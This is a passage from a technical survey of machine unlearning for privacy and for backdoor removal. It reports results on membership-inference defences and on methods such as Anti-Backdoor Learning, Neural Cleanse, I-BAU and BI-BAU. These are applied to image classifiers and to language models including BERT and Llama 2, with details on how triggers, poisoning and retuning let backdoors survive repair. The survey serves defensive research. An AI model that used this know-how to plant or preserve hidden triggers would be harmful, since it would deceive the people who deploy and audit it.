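The best protection came from noisy training, the usual method for differential privacy. Aerni and colleagues added so little noise that ε was in the thousands, too high for the formal guarantee to be meaningful. The method still protected the mislabelled pictures far better than RelaxLoss at about the same accuracy. A likely reason is that it caps each example's gradient, which limits how much one odd picture can change the parameters, whereas RelaxLoss controls only the batch average. However, when Aerni and colleagues raised the accuracy of noisy training to about 91.8%, the attacker identified 63.2%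 of the worst-case pictures. They suspect that very accurate classifiers have to memorise some rare examples, which would fit Feldman and Zhang's finding that some memorised pictures help with similar rare ones.

HAMP and SELENA fail for different reasons. HAMP works partly by replacing the probabilities in each answer with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. This defeats attacks that rely on confidence, but the model still behaves differently on members. Aerni and colleagues had the model classify 18 shifted and mirrored versions of each picture and used only whether each answer was correct. On ordinary pictures, this attack identified almost three times as many members as the confidence-based one.

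SELENA comes closer to removing a picture's influence on the model's output for that picture. It trains 25 teacher models on overlapping parts of the data, and a final student learns how to classify each training picture only from teachers that never saw it. For a picture considered alone, this provably reveals nothing about its membership. But if the training set contains a mislabelled picture and a near-copy of it, some of the teachers that never saw the near-copy did see the mislabelled picture, and they pass its wrong label on to the student through the near-copy. The attacker identified 13.8% of mislabelled pictures without added copies, 52.7% when each had a copy that was in the training set half the time, and 99.7% when the copies were always present. Removing a picture's direct influence on the model's output for it is therefore not enough, because a similar picture can carry the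 same influence.

Aerni and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that access to the parameters does not help. Some image networks learn from unlabelled pictures before a simple classifier is trained on top of them. An attack on the part trained without labels was about three times as effective as a standard attack on the finished classifier, probably because that part was trained with a different loss from the classifier's.

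All these results are for CIFAR-10, and the mislabelled pictures approximate the worst natural cases. RelaxLoss might still be useful to an operator who only wants to reduce average exposure, since it adds hardly any computation. It is a poor choice for an operator who has promised to protect each individual, and like any membership inference defence, it does not fulfil a deletion request.

### Unlearning exposed records after training

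An operator may discover only after training, through an audit, that certain people's records are easy to identify. In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) asked whether unlearning such records would protect them. They compared plain gradient ascent and SCRUB, both described in the previous section, with SFTC, which fine-tunes the model on the retain set while deliberately confusing it about the forget set.

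They used two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and a set of faces) and two tabular ones (shopping histories and hospital discharges), and trained a simple, an intermediate and a complex network on each. To make the attacks as strong as possible, they overtrained the networks until training accuracy was about 30 percentage points above test accuracy. They then unlearned 20% of the training examples over 30 passes, and ran a membership attack after every pass. The attack used a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, trained on the outputs of five shadow models to distinguish members from non-members.

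The table gives approximate attack accuracies on CIFAR-10 at the start and end of the recorded run. The attacker had to distinguish training examples from unseen ones.

| Method | Network | Forgotten examples | Retained examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Simple | 83% → 77% | 82% → 82% |
| SCRUB | Simple | 83% → 55% | 83% → 75% |
| SCRUB | Complex | 88% → 84% | 88% → 88% |
| SFTC | Simple | 62% → 46% | Above 80% throughout |
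| SFTC | Complex | 50% → 40% | 42% → 90% |

SCRUB on the simple network looks like the best result, but the same method hardly helped on the complex one. SFTC protected the forgotten examples on the complex network, but its fine-tuning made the model more confident about the retained examples, and the attacker's accuracy on them rose from 42% to 90%. If an operator unlearns the records of a few exposed people this way, many others may become easier to identify.

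If the attacker sees equal numbers of forgotten and unseen examples, an attack accuracy of 40% means weaker protection than 50%, because reversing every guess gives 60%. The forgotten examples still differ from the unseen ones, but in the opposite direction, as they do after too much gradient ascent.

When to stop matters as much here as it did for deletion. On the simple face classifier, the attack was right about 90% of the time at the start of gradient ascent. After 22 passes, its accuracy was 75% on the forgotten faces and still 90% on the retained ones. After 29 passes, the figures were 48% and 65%, but by then the model had probably become worse at classifying. Tsiolakis and colleagues acknowledge that 30 passes usually ruin a model's predictions. A ruined model's predictions contain little information about its members, so a low attack score at the end of a run can be a sign of damage.

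Small changes to the learning rate also had large effects, and Tsiolakis and colleagues chose the rates that gave the strongest defence. The results therefore show what unlearning can achieve when carefully tuned against a known attack, and an operator facing an unknown attacker should expect weaker protection. The forget set was also a fixed share of the training data rather than records that an audit had singled out, so the experiment does not show how well unlearning protects the most exposed people.

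It also cannot show whether the examples' influence is gone, because the results include no retrained model for comparison. A defence against membership inference does not strictly need that comparison. It succeeds if no attacker can tell the forgotten records from unseen ones, even if the forgotten records still affect the model's answers to other inputs. A deletion request, however, would not be met if that influence remained.

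### Training the model against an auditor

Di, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, build the attack into the unlearning itself. They describe a game in which the operator first adjusts the model and an auditor then responds with the best membership attack it can find. The operator minimises

average loss on the retain set + a × auditor's score

where a is a weight, and the score measures how well the auditor separates forgotten pictures from held-out ones.

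Each round begins with ordinary gradient descent on the retain set. The program then collects the model's outputs for the forgotten images and for an equal number of held-out images. It trains the auditor, a linear support vector machine, on some of these outputs to find the best straight boundary between the two groups. It then scores the auditor on the remaining outputs and changes the model to lower that score.

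The last step is difficult because the auditor's boundary moves when the model changes. Di and colleagues calculate this movement with implicit differentiation. For example, suppose the auditor always places a threshold w halfway between the average loss m of the forgotten pictures and the average loss h of the held-out ones. Then 2w − m − h = 0, which must still hold after any small change, so raising m by 0.02 with h fixed raises w by 0.01. For a support vector machine, the equation becomes a system of conditions for the best boundary, and the same reasoning gives the boundary's response to every output. The computation grows with the cube of the size of the auditor's problem, which favours simple auditors.

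They tested the method on a ResNet-18 that had to forget a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures.

| Measure | Retrained model | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | Trained against auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 92.9% | 93.0% | 92.5% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy on forgotten pictures | 92.3% | Above 99.9% | 99.6% | 93.5% |
| Attack accuracy | 50.7% | 55.0% | 55.3% | 52.0% |
| Time | 14.9 minutes | 0.2 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

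Of the four methods, the auditor's came closest to retraining as measured by the attack, and it took a tenth of the time. Its test accuracy was 3.5 points lower than the retrained model's, and 6.6 points lower on CIFAR-100. In an earlier version of the paper, Di, Yu and colleagues (2024) varied the auditor's weight from 0.05 to 5 and found no consistent trend towards the retrained model across all the measures.

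The comparison also uses a weak attack and weak rival methods. The best and worst attack results in the table differ by only about five percentage points, so there was little to gain from better protection. Di and colleagues chose the settings for every method by validation accuracy minus attack accuracy. When the attack is this weak, a method can score well while barely changing the model. Gradient ascent seems to have done this, since the model still recognised nearly every picture it was meant to forget. Di and colleagues also tested the finished models with the same kind of attack that the new method had trained against.

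Di and colleagues explicitly assume that if the auditor cannot tell forgotten pictures from test pictures, the forgotten pictures' influence is gone. Their results on deleting a whole class show that the converse does not hold. A model retrained without one CIFAR-10 class has no trace of the deleted pictures, but the auditor still separated them from the test pictures 99.4% of the time, because the model gets that class wrong. In this case, a method that drove the auditor's score down to 50% would make the model less like the retrained one.

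The assumption is more reasonable for a random forget set, but still not safe. Suppose that after retraining, a forgotten picture of a frog would have a loss of 0.15 and a forgotten picture of a half-hidden cat would have a loss of 2.0. If unlearning swaps these losses, the collection of losses is the same as after retraining, and an auditor that looks only at losses would find nothing wrong. But the cat's loss is much too low for a picture the model has never seen, so an attacker with a separate rule for each picture could still identify it as a training picture. The auditor also doesn't check how the forgotten pictures affect the model's answers for other inputs, which is how SELENA leaked.

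A stronger auditor can narrow the gap. When Di and colleagues replaced the support vector machine with the likelihood-ratio attack, which does use a rule for each picture, attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 52.0% to 51.5%. Test accuracy also fell, to 88.7%, and the run took 8.3 minutes. An operator with the original data would therefore do better to retrain, which takes about seven minutes longer but produces a model four points more accurate and is certain to remove the pictures' influence.

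## Erasing a backdoor from a trained model

An operator can use gradient ascent more freely to erase a backdoor than to delete a private record, because erasing a backdoor is meant to produce a high loss on poisoned examples, such as an image of a frog stamped with the trigger and labelled "ship". Too much ascent can still damage the model or make it classify the stamped frog as neither a frog nor a ship.

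Erasing a backdoor takes four steps. First, the operator finds poisoned examples or, without the training data, reconstructs the trigger from the model. Next, the operator weakens the link between the trigger and its target label, either by raising the loss on pictures containing the trigger and labelled with the target, or by training on pictures containing the trigger with their true labels. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures somewhat, so the operator restores it by training on clean data, often in the same run. Finally, the operator tests the model again with the known trigger and with others.

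### Isolating the poison during training

Someone who trains a model on untrusted data has the poisoned examples but does not know which they are. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) identify these examples by how fast the model learns them. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with each of nine attacks in turn. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned pictures was almost zero after two passes through the data, well before the loss on clean pictures fell that low. The model learns the poisoned pictures faster because a single rule, such as "a white square means ship", fits thousands of them, whereas telling cats from dogs takes many features.

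Deleting the pictures with the lowest losses early in training does not solve the problem. Some poisoned pictures still have a high loss at that point, and several attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. If the operator waits longer, many clean pictures have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore keeps the two groups apart. For the first 20 of 100 passes, the training program replaces the loss ℓ with

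sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ

As in flooding, the step becomes gradient ascent when the loss falls below the threshold, here 0.5, so clean pictures stay near that level. The rule applies to poisoned pictures as well, but Li and colleagues found that their loss falls so fast that it drops below the threshold anyway. After the twentieth pass, the program isolates the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses. For the remaining 80 passes, it minimises

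average loss on the other 99% − average loss on the isolated 1%

With 5,000 poisoned pictures among 50,000, even a perfect selection isolates only 500 and leaves 4,500 in ordinary training. The 500 can still outweigh the 4,500 because the formula averages over each set separately. The 4,500 make up 9% of the ordinary training set, while the 500 make up all of the isolated set. If every poisoned picture had the same gradient, the ascent that weakens the backdoor would be about 11 times as strong as the descent that reinforces it. The ratio falls to 2 when half the training set is poisoned, and to 1.4 at 70%.

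With 10% of the training data poisoned, the defence reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%, while clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary test pictures) rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%. With half the data poisoned, it reduced the success rate from 100% to between 5% and 27% across four attacks. At 70%, two of the four still succeeded more than 60% of the time. When the training data contained no poison, the defence reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points, so using it unnecessarily does little harm.

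Li and colleagues also compared ways of using the isolated pictures, this time with 20% of the data isolated. Fine-tuning the whole backdoored model on the remaining pictures left the attack success rate at 99.1%, because clean pictures without a white square don't contradict the rule about white squares. Retraining from scratch on the remaining pictures lowered it to 11.2%, and ascent to 3.0%.

These were strong results for 2021, but the defence relies on the backdoor being easy to learn. The loss fell somewhat more slowly for two attacks that work on a network's internal features. The defence was also weaker against a trigger blended into the whole picture, which still succeeded 16% of the time, and one that combines features of several classes, which still succeeded 30% of the time.

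### Reconstructing the trigger

An operator who has downloaded a finished model usually has no access to its training data, poisoned or clean. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) recovers a trigger from the model with the help of some clean pictures. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern and a mask, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1:

stamped picture = (1 − mask) × picture + mask × pattern

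For each class, an optimiser searches for the smallest mask that makes clean pictures come out as that class. It minimises

average loss of the stamped pictures with that class as label + λ × total size of the mask

where λ sets how strongly a large mask counts against a candidate. If the white square is three pixels wide, nine pixels are enough to turn any picture into a "ship". Turning every picture into a "truck", for which there is no backdoor, would probably require changing a large part of the image. A class with an unusually small mask is therefore the likely target. The operator stamps the recovered pattern on clean pictures, keeps their true labels and fine-tunes the model on them.

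A target class's small mask stands out only if most classes are not targets. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested Neural Cleanse on a backdoor that makes the model label each class as the next one, so all ten classes are targets. The defence lowered the attack success rate only from 85.0% to 82.9%. Neural Cleanse's search also assumes the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that such methods fail when the trigger is a change of style across the whole image.

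Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, use ascent in place of true labels. Their method, BAERASER, trains small generators to produce patterns for every class and keeps those that fool the model on most clean pictures. It then minimises

α × (loss on clean pictures − loss on stamped pictures with the target label) + β × weighted sum of the parameter changes

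Each parameter's weight in the penalty is the size of the gradient of the loss on clean pictures, so the penalty is largest for the parameters that matter most for classifying clean pictures. With 2,500 clean pictures, BAERASER reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.3% to 8.2%. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy fell by less than 5%, but in their CIFAR-10 results it fell from 83.9% to 74.7%.

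The ratio of β to α sets the balance between removing the backdoor and preserving accuracy. For one attack on a model with 84.2% accuracy, a ratio of 0.001 left an attack success rate of 4.4% and an accuracy of 62.8%, while a ratio of 100 left an attack success rate of 30.4% and an accuracy of 75.6%.

### Adversarial unlearning

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger once and then repairs the model. The repair may only make the model ignore that particular reconstruction, while a slightly different pattern still works. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat the search and the repair as one problem:

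minimise over the model's parameters θ: the maximum over δ of the average loss on (picture + δ) with its true label

Here δ is a change to the pixels, and its overall size may not exceed a fixed limit. The maximisation searches for the most harmful trigger, and the minimisation trains the model to resist it. All the pictures share the same δ, because a trigger has to work on any picture. The operator does not need to know the target label, because the search is only for a δ that makes the true label unlikely.

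A simple approach alternates between finding a δ and training the model as if that δ were fixed. Its results varied widely across 20 runs. The worst δ changes whenever the model changes, and the search for it always stops before reaching the true maximum. Zeng and colleagues' method, I-BAU, corrects for this with implicit differentiation, which Di and colleagues also used to follow their auditor's moving boundary.

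A loss of θδ − δ²/2, where θ and δ are single numbers and θ = 2, illustrates the correction. The worst δ is 2, and the gradient with respect to θ is then 2. If the search stops halfway, at δ = 1, treating δ as fixed gives a gradient of 1, half the right value. The correction adds the indirect effect of θ on the loss through δ. The loss rises with δ at a rate of θ − δ = 1, and the worst δ increases by the same amount as θ, so the indirect effect is 1 × 1 = 1 and the corrected gradient is 2. For a real network, the correction is only approximate.

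On CIFAR-10, one round of I-BAU typically brought the attack success rate below 20% in about 7 seconds, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. It also worked when every class was a target, reducing the rate from 85.0% to 10.5%, although accuracy fell from 86.4% to 80.3%. The difference between the methods was largest when clean data were scarce. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU cut the success rate of one attack from 100% to 4.0% and lowered accuracy by eight points, while Neural Cleanse left the success rate at 99.9%.

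### Repairing with a small adapter

I-BAU and BAERASER can change any of the model's parameters, which makes it easy to damage its other abilities. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) restricts the changes to a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a product of two thin matrices added to a frozen weight matrix. Training the adapter changes 8,000 to 16,000 parameters, whereas a full repair of the same networks changes 8 million to 87 million.

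The method also uses adapters to find the target class. For each class, it trains an adapter on clean pictures of that class, then measures how large the resulting weight change is and how closely it aligns with the existing weights. A model with a backdoor to "ship" already has a strong route to that label, so the adapter for "ship" should need only a small, well-aligned change. When 20% of the training data was poisoned, the method picked the right class 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. A second set of adapters uses synthetic pictures, and if the two sets point to different classes, the method repairs more than one class.

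The repair follows Neural Cleanse. It reconstructs the trigger as a mask and a pattern, stamps the trigger on clean pictures, and trains the adapter on their true labels. If the mask is large and diffuse, the reconstruction has probably failed, so the method fine-tunes on clean pictures instead.

Over four datasets and three kinds of trigger, the adapter repair left an average attack success rate of 19.9% and clean accuracy of 78.2%. The median attack success rate was only 9.7%, so most repairs worked and a few failed badly. In the same tests, I-BAU had a lower average attack success rate, 8.3%, but its accuracy fell to 54.6%. This is far worse than in Zeng and colleagues' own experiments, so the settings seem to matter a great deal. These figures cover only models whose target class the adapter method had identified correctly. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, the classes it chose to repair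 included the target only 42% of the time.

The table compares the methods on a small patch trigger in CIFAR-10. The networks and the amounts of poisoned data vary, so small differences in the results mean little.

| Method | Data the operator needs | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | The poisoned training set, no clean pictures | 100% → 3.0% | 85.4% → 86.1% |
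| Neural Cleanse | 5,000 clean pictures | 98.3% → 8.8% | 84.9% → 83.4% |
| BAERASER | 2,500 clean pictures | 98.8% → 8.0% | 83.8% → 79.3% |
| I-BAU | 5,000 clean pictures (100 in one test) | 98.3% → 12.3% | 84.9% → 83.4% |
| LoRA as Oracle | 2,500 clean pictures | 99% → 26.8% | 72.0% after repair |

### When the trigger moves to another class

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, found that plain gradient ascent often leaves the trigger working but changes the class it leads to. They call this trigger shifting, and the attack success rate does not measure it.

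Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to explain why gradient ascent may not restore the correct label. For an image of a frog stamped with the trigger and labelled "ship", the gradient for the "ship" score is that class's probability minus 1, and the gradient for every other class's score is that class's probability. Ascent therefore lowers the score for "ship" and raises all the others, with the largest increase going to the class that already ranks second, whether or not it is the true class.

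Suppose there are only three classes, and the model gives a stamped frog the probabilities in the first row of the table. The gradient is −0.10 for "ship", 0.02 for "frog" and 0.08 for "truck". The other rows show the results of applying gradient ascent directly to the three scores, with a step size of 5.

| Ascent steps | Ship (target) | Frog (true class) | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
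| 1 | 79.4% | 3.2% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 5.1% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 99.1% |

After three steps the attack has failed, but the model assigns almost all the probability to "truck" for an image of a frog, and "frog" is less likely than it was at the start. Training on the true label avoids this. From the same starting point, one descent step of the same size on the label "frog" raises the probability of "frog" to 97.7%.

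In a real network, the gradient ascent steps change parameters that all pictures share. If "truck" is the network's second-highest-scoring label for most pictures stamped with the white square, ascent can turn the square into a trigger for "truck". Ordinary training on clean pictures does not prevent this, because none of them contains the square.

Ascent does not always shift the trigger. In Liu and colleagues' BAERASER examples, the stamped pictures returned to their true classes within eight rounds. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that ascent on pictures with the real trigger worked well on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. But when the operator had to use a reconstructed trigger, ascent often removed the backdoor while greatly reducing accuracy on clean pictures. Restricting the change to the direction of a task vector (the difference in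 parameters that training on a task makes) gave steadier results.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, robust gradient ascent, adds a penalty that adjusts during the run to stop ascent from going too far. Chapagain and colleagues drop ascent altogether. They take a clean text, insert the trigger into a copy and train the model to treat both alike. Their loss adds four terms:

- the ordinary loss on the clean text
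- the KL divergence between the two outputs, taken in both directions
- a measure of the difference between the model's internal signals for the two texts
- a penalty on moving the parameters away from their original values

If the model classifies the clean text correctly, the second term moves its prediction for the triggered copy towards the true class. The term also limits the trigger's effect. By Pinsker's inequality, when the KL divergence is at most ε, inserting the trigger changes the probability of any class by at most √(ε/2), which is 0.10 for ε = 0.02. This limit holds only for texts and triggers for which the divergence is that small.

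### Backdoors in language models

Chapagain and colleagues tested this method on language models that classify text. They used BERT, an older model with 110 million parameters, a smaller version of it, and three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2). The tasks were to judge film reviews as positive or negative, detect hate speech and sort news by topic. The trigger was a rare word, a fixed phrase or an unusual sentence structure. To poison the data, they inserted the trigger into 10% of the texts outside the target class and relabelled them.

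The method first has to find the trigger. A clustering program groups the training texts by the internal signals they produce in the model and marks small, tight groups as suspect. Words, phrases or structures that are much more common in those groups are taken as the estimated trigger.

The table gives results before and after unlearning. Accuracy with the trigger is the share of all test texts, including those from the target class, that the model labels correctly when they contain the trigger.

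| Model, task and trigger | Attack success rate | Accuracy with the trigger | The same for a retrained model | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics, rare word | 99.9% → 9.3% | 25.1% → 90.4% | 89.6% | 90.4% → 90.7% |
| Llama 2, film reviews, sentence structure | 93.1% → 20.0% | 53.2% → 79.4% | 79.0% | 95.2% → 94.2% |
| BERT, hate speech, sentence structure | 99.7% → 47.6% | 50.1% → 74.7% | 74.8% | 94.9% → 95.1% |
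| Qwen2, news topics, sentence structure | 99.5% → 28.7% | 25.4% → 75.6% | 80.9% | 90.6% → 90.0% |

The unlearned hate speech classifier still has an attack success rate of 47.6%, but it is about as accurate with the trigger as a model trained without any poison. The trigger rewrites a message into an unusual structure, which makes it harder to classify even for a clean model, so much of the 47.6% is probably ordinary error. The news classifier in the last row is still about five points below its retrained counterpart.

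The opposite mistake is also possible. On the same Llama 2 film reviews, negative preference optimisation, the softened form of ascent described earlier, reduced the attack success rate to 6.0%, compared with 20.0% in the table. But its accuracy with the trigger was only 66.9%, 12 points below the retrained model's. The attack had made the model label negative reviews as positive. About half the test reviews are positive, so these two figures imply that the unlearned model labelled roughly 60% of the positive reviews as negative when they contained the trigger. The results varied a lot between runs, but on average the trigger's effect had reversed. With only two classes, raising the loss on "positive" can only push the model towards "negative".

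In 30 of 45 combinations of model, task and trigger, the new method came closer than the best rival to the retrained model's accuracy on inputs containing the trigger. It clearly failed for Mistral on news topics with the sentence-structure trigger, and the best rival did no better. With the new method, the attack still succeeded 69.1% of the time, and accuracy on inputs containing the trigger was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model.

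Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how accurately the clustering found the poisoned texts, so it is unclear whether such failures come from the clustering or the unlearning. They also tested only classification. A model that writes free text has no short list of labels to which a trigger could shift its output, and a tester would have to judge whether the whole answer matches what a clean model might write.

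### Why one failed trigger is not enough

Even if a repaired model correctly classifies pictures containing the attacker's trigger, the repair may have affected only that trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) searched backdoored models for alternative triggers, which are patterns that the attacker never used but that also lead to the target label. Unlearning the original trigger left other triggers working. Unlearning the alternatives was also unreliable, since attack success stayed above 95% for three of the attacks on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning on pictures stamped with alternative triggers and given their true labels.

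A network turns a picture into internal signals before it scores the classes. The white square produces a particular combination of signals, which the model has learned to classify as "ship". Fine-tuning can stop the square from producing this combination without changing how the model classifies it. Any other pattern that produces the combination will then still result in "ship".

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines complete removal more strictly. The repaired model must give the same outputs as a clean model on both ordinary and triggered inputs. The paper treats the model's history as three tasks learned in sequence: the clean task, the backdoor and the unlearning. Continual learning is the study of models trained this way, which often forget an earlier task when they learn a new one.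 Here the operator wants the model to forget the backdoor and keep the clean task.

For a network that behaves almost linearly in its parameters, Zhu and colleagues derive two conditions for erasing a backdoor without harming the clean task. The unlearning updates must run directly against the parameter change that the backdoor caused, and at right angles to the change that taught the clean task. Both conditions can hold only if those two changes are at right angles to each other. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, undoing a backdoor change of length 1 also moves the parameters back by 0.5 along the clean direction, and the model loses some of what it learned about the clean task.

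The conditions also imply that the operator should train on pictures that the backdoored model labels "ship" but a clean model would label correctly. I-BAU's search does not require that a clean model would be correct, so it may find a change that would cause any model to mislabel the picture. Since the operator has no clean model, Zhu and colleagues use the partly repaired model instead. Their method, BI-BAU, alternates between making these pictures and training on them with their true labels.

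In tests of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean pictures, BI-BAU reduced the average attack success rate from 99.6% to 1.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to 85.6%. In the same tests, the average success rate was 28.1% after Neural Cleanse and 33.8% after I-BAU. Both reduced the success rate of the simple patch trigger to 1.5% or less, but failed against Narcissus, an attack that keeps the true labels on its poisoned pictures and mixes the trigger with genuine features of the target class. BI-BAU reduced Narcissus's success rate from 99.8% to 2.2%, but accuracy fell by nine points, as expected from the argument about angles.

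Zhu and colleagues then tried to restore the backdoors. In a retuning attack, the attacker fine-tunes the repaired model for a few passes on data containing a small number of poisoned examples. Any model could learn a backdoor from enough poisoned data, so the repaired model should be compared with a clean one. Clean models strongly resisted the same fine-tuning. In a query attack, the attacker cannot change the model and uses only its answers to work out how to alter each picture. The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10. In the first row, the operator knows the real trigger and fine-tunes the model on pictures containing it, with their true labels.

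| Repair | Attack success after repair | After retuning | Under the query attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trigger known | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% | 87.4% |
| BTI-DBF (trigger reconstruction) | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% | 85.9% |
| SAU (adversarial unlearning) | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% | 84.4% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% | 84.2% |

SAU reduced the patch trigger's attack success rate to 3.0%, but retuning raised it to 96.9%. An operator who tested only the original trigger would have judged that model safe. Removal can also fail when the defender knows the real trigger. When the trigger imitated a reflection in glass, fine-tuning on it reduced the success rate to 2.6%, but retuning raised it back to 70.8%. BI-BAU was also less reliable on a vision transformer, where retuning raised the patch backdoor's success rate from 3.3% to 55.0% in one version of the method.

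After a repair, the operator should measure accuracy on inputs with the trigger separately for each true class, to show whether the backdoor has shifted to another label. They should also rerun the trigger search on the repaired model, since a small mask for any class suggests that a usable trigger remains. If a clean model of the same type is available, a stricter test is to retune copies of both models with a few poisoned examples. If the repaired model relearns the backdoor much faster than the clean one, it has kept part of the backdoor.

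## Removing poison when only part of it has been found

An operator who inspects the training data may find only some of the poisoned examples. In the earlier example, the attacker stamped a white square on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures and labelled them "ship", and the operator found 400. A model retrained without those 400 can still learn the backdoor from the 100 that were missed. The retrained model is therefore the wrong target here, although it is the standard to match in a privacy deletion.

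The 100 missed pictures make up only 0.2% of the data, but they all train the model to follow the same rule, and no clean picture contradicts it. Goel and colleagues got similar results when the attacker had poisoned only 100 pictures in total, so the missed pictures could well be enough to create a backdoor on their own.

Missed examples do less harm when the mistakes share no pattern. If the 500 pictures had random wrong labels instead, a retrained model would memorise the 100 that the operator missed, but the damage would hardly spread to other pictures. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, use "regularity" for the degree to which bad data shares a pattern, and a few missed examples matter more as regularity increases.

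### The first tests

Goel and colleagues named this task corrective unlearning. They assume that the bad examples the operator has found are a random sample of all the bad ones, as would happen if the operator had carefully checked a random part of the training set.

The first test added a small patch of white pixels to 1% of the training pictures. Retraining brought no improvement when the operator had found less than 80% of the poison, and even finding 80% was not enough. SCRUB and fine-tuning on the retain set also did poorly, since both train on the missed poison. The second test swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, which make up 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Retraining improved steadily as the operator found more of these wrong labels, probably because each removal left the correct labels with a larger majority.

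One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the patch backdoor when the operator had found only 50 of the 500 poisoned pictures (10%). It took 1.8 minutes, while retraining took 50. It failed completely on the cats and dogs whose labels had been swapped.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, designed the method for privacy deletions. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the training data as a whole:

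1. For each training picture, the program computes the gradient of the loss and squares every entry. The average for a parameter over all pictures is its overall importance.
2. It computes the same average over the forget set alone.
3. It divides the second average by the first and selects every parameter whose ratio is above a threshold α.
4. It multiplies each selected parameter by λ ÷ ratio, where λ is a setting. If that factor is above 1, the parameter stays as it is.

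With α = 10 and λ = 1, a parameter with a ratio of 50 shrinks to 2% of its value, and one with a ratio of 3 does not change.

No training follows, so the model cannot relearn the rule from the missed poison. The missed poison still counts towards the overall importance, but its effect is small. Suppose a parameter that detects the white square has an importance of 100 on stamped pictures and 0.1 on clean ones. With 500 stamped pictures among 50,000, its overall importance is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 1.1, and the ratio of its importance on stamped pictures to its overall importance is about 91. This ratio is the same whether the operator has found 50 of the stamped pictures or all 500, as long as those found are typical. If the attacker had stamped 20% of the training set, however, the ratio would be only about 5, and a threshold of 10 would miss the parameter.

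The method failed on cats and dogs because no small group of parameters was responsible for the confusion. Goel and colleagues found a few parameters with ratios as high as 800 for the patch, but none above 200 for the swapped labels. The confusion seems to be spread over many parameters that the model also needs to recognise ordinary cats and dogs.

Even where the method worked, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. The results also depended heavily on α and λ.

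### Potion: fewer wrong parameters and a stopping rule

*Potion* attributes much of this damage to errors in the importance estimates. If a parameter's overall importance is wrongly estimated as almost zero, the ratio becomes huge, and the program shrinks a parameter that the model needs. *Potion* measures importance by how strongly a parameter affects the length of the model's output vector. An earlier variant used the squared length, which produces more extreme values and so causes the program to select more parameters wrongly.

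Potion also changes how the operator chooses α. It lowers α step by step until the model's predictions on the poison already found match the poisoned labels less than 20% as often as they did originally. The threshold is above zero because about a tenth of the pictures that the attacker stamped at random already showed the target class, so their labels are correct. Accuracy on the remaining training data would be a misleading guide because it falls when the repair succeeds. When the repaired model classifies a missed stamped frog as a frog, the prediction counts as an error because the picture is still labelled "ship".

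The table gives averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 0.2% to 2% of the training data poisoned. "Poison healed" is accuracy on pictures with the trigger, as a percentage of what a model retrained without any poison achieves. The first two columns of results cover cases where the operator had found 10% to 100% of the poison.

| Method | Poison healed | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) | Poison healed with one example found |
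|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% |
| Retraining without the found poison | 40.7% | +0.04 | 19.5% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.4% | −5.68 | 18.2% |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.41 | 68.0% |

When given only one poisoned image, Selective Synaptic Dampening had no effect. Potion repaired about 60% of the harm, raising the score from 18.2% to 68.0% out of a possible 100%, though the amount repaired varied a lot between cases.

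### Tracing one failure back to the training data

An operator may notice a backdoor when the deployed model makes a strange mistake, before finding any poisoned training example. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one such mistake, for example an image of a frog, stamped with the trigger, that the model labels "ship".

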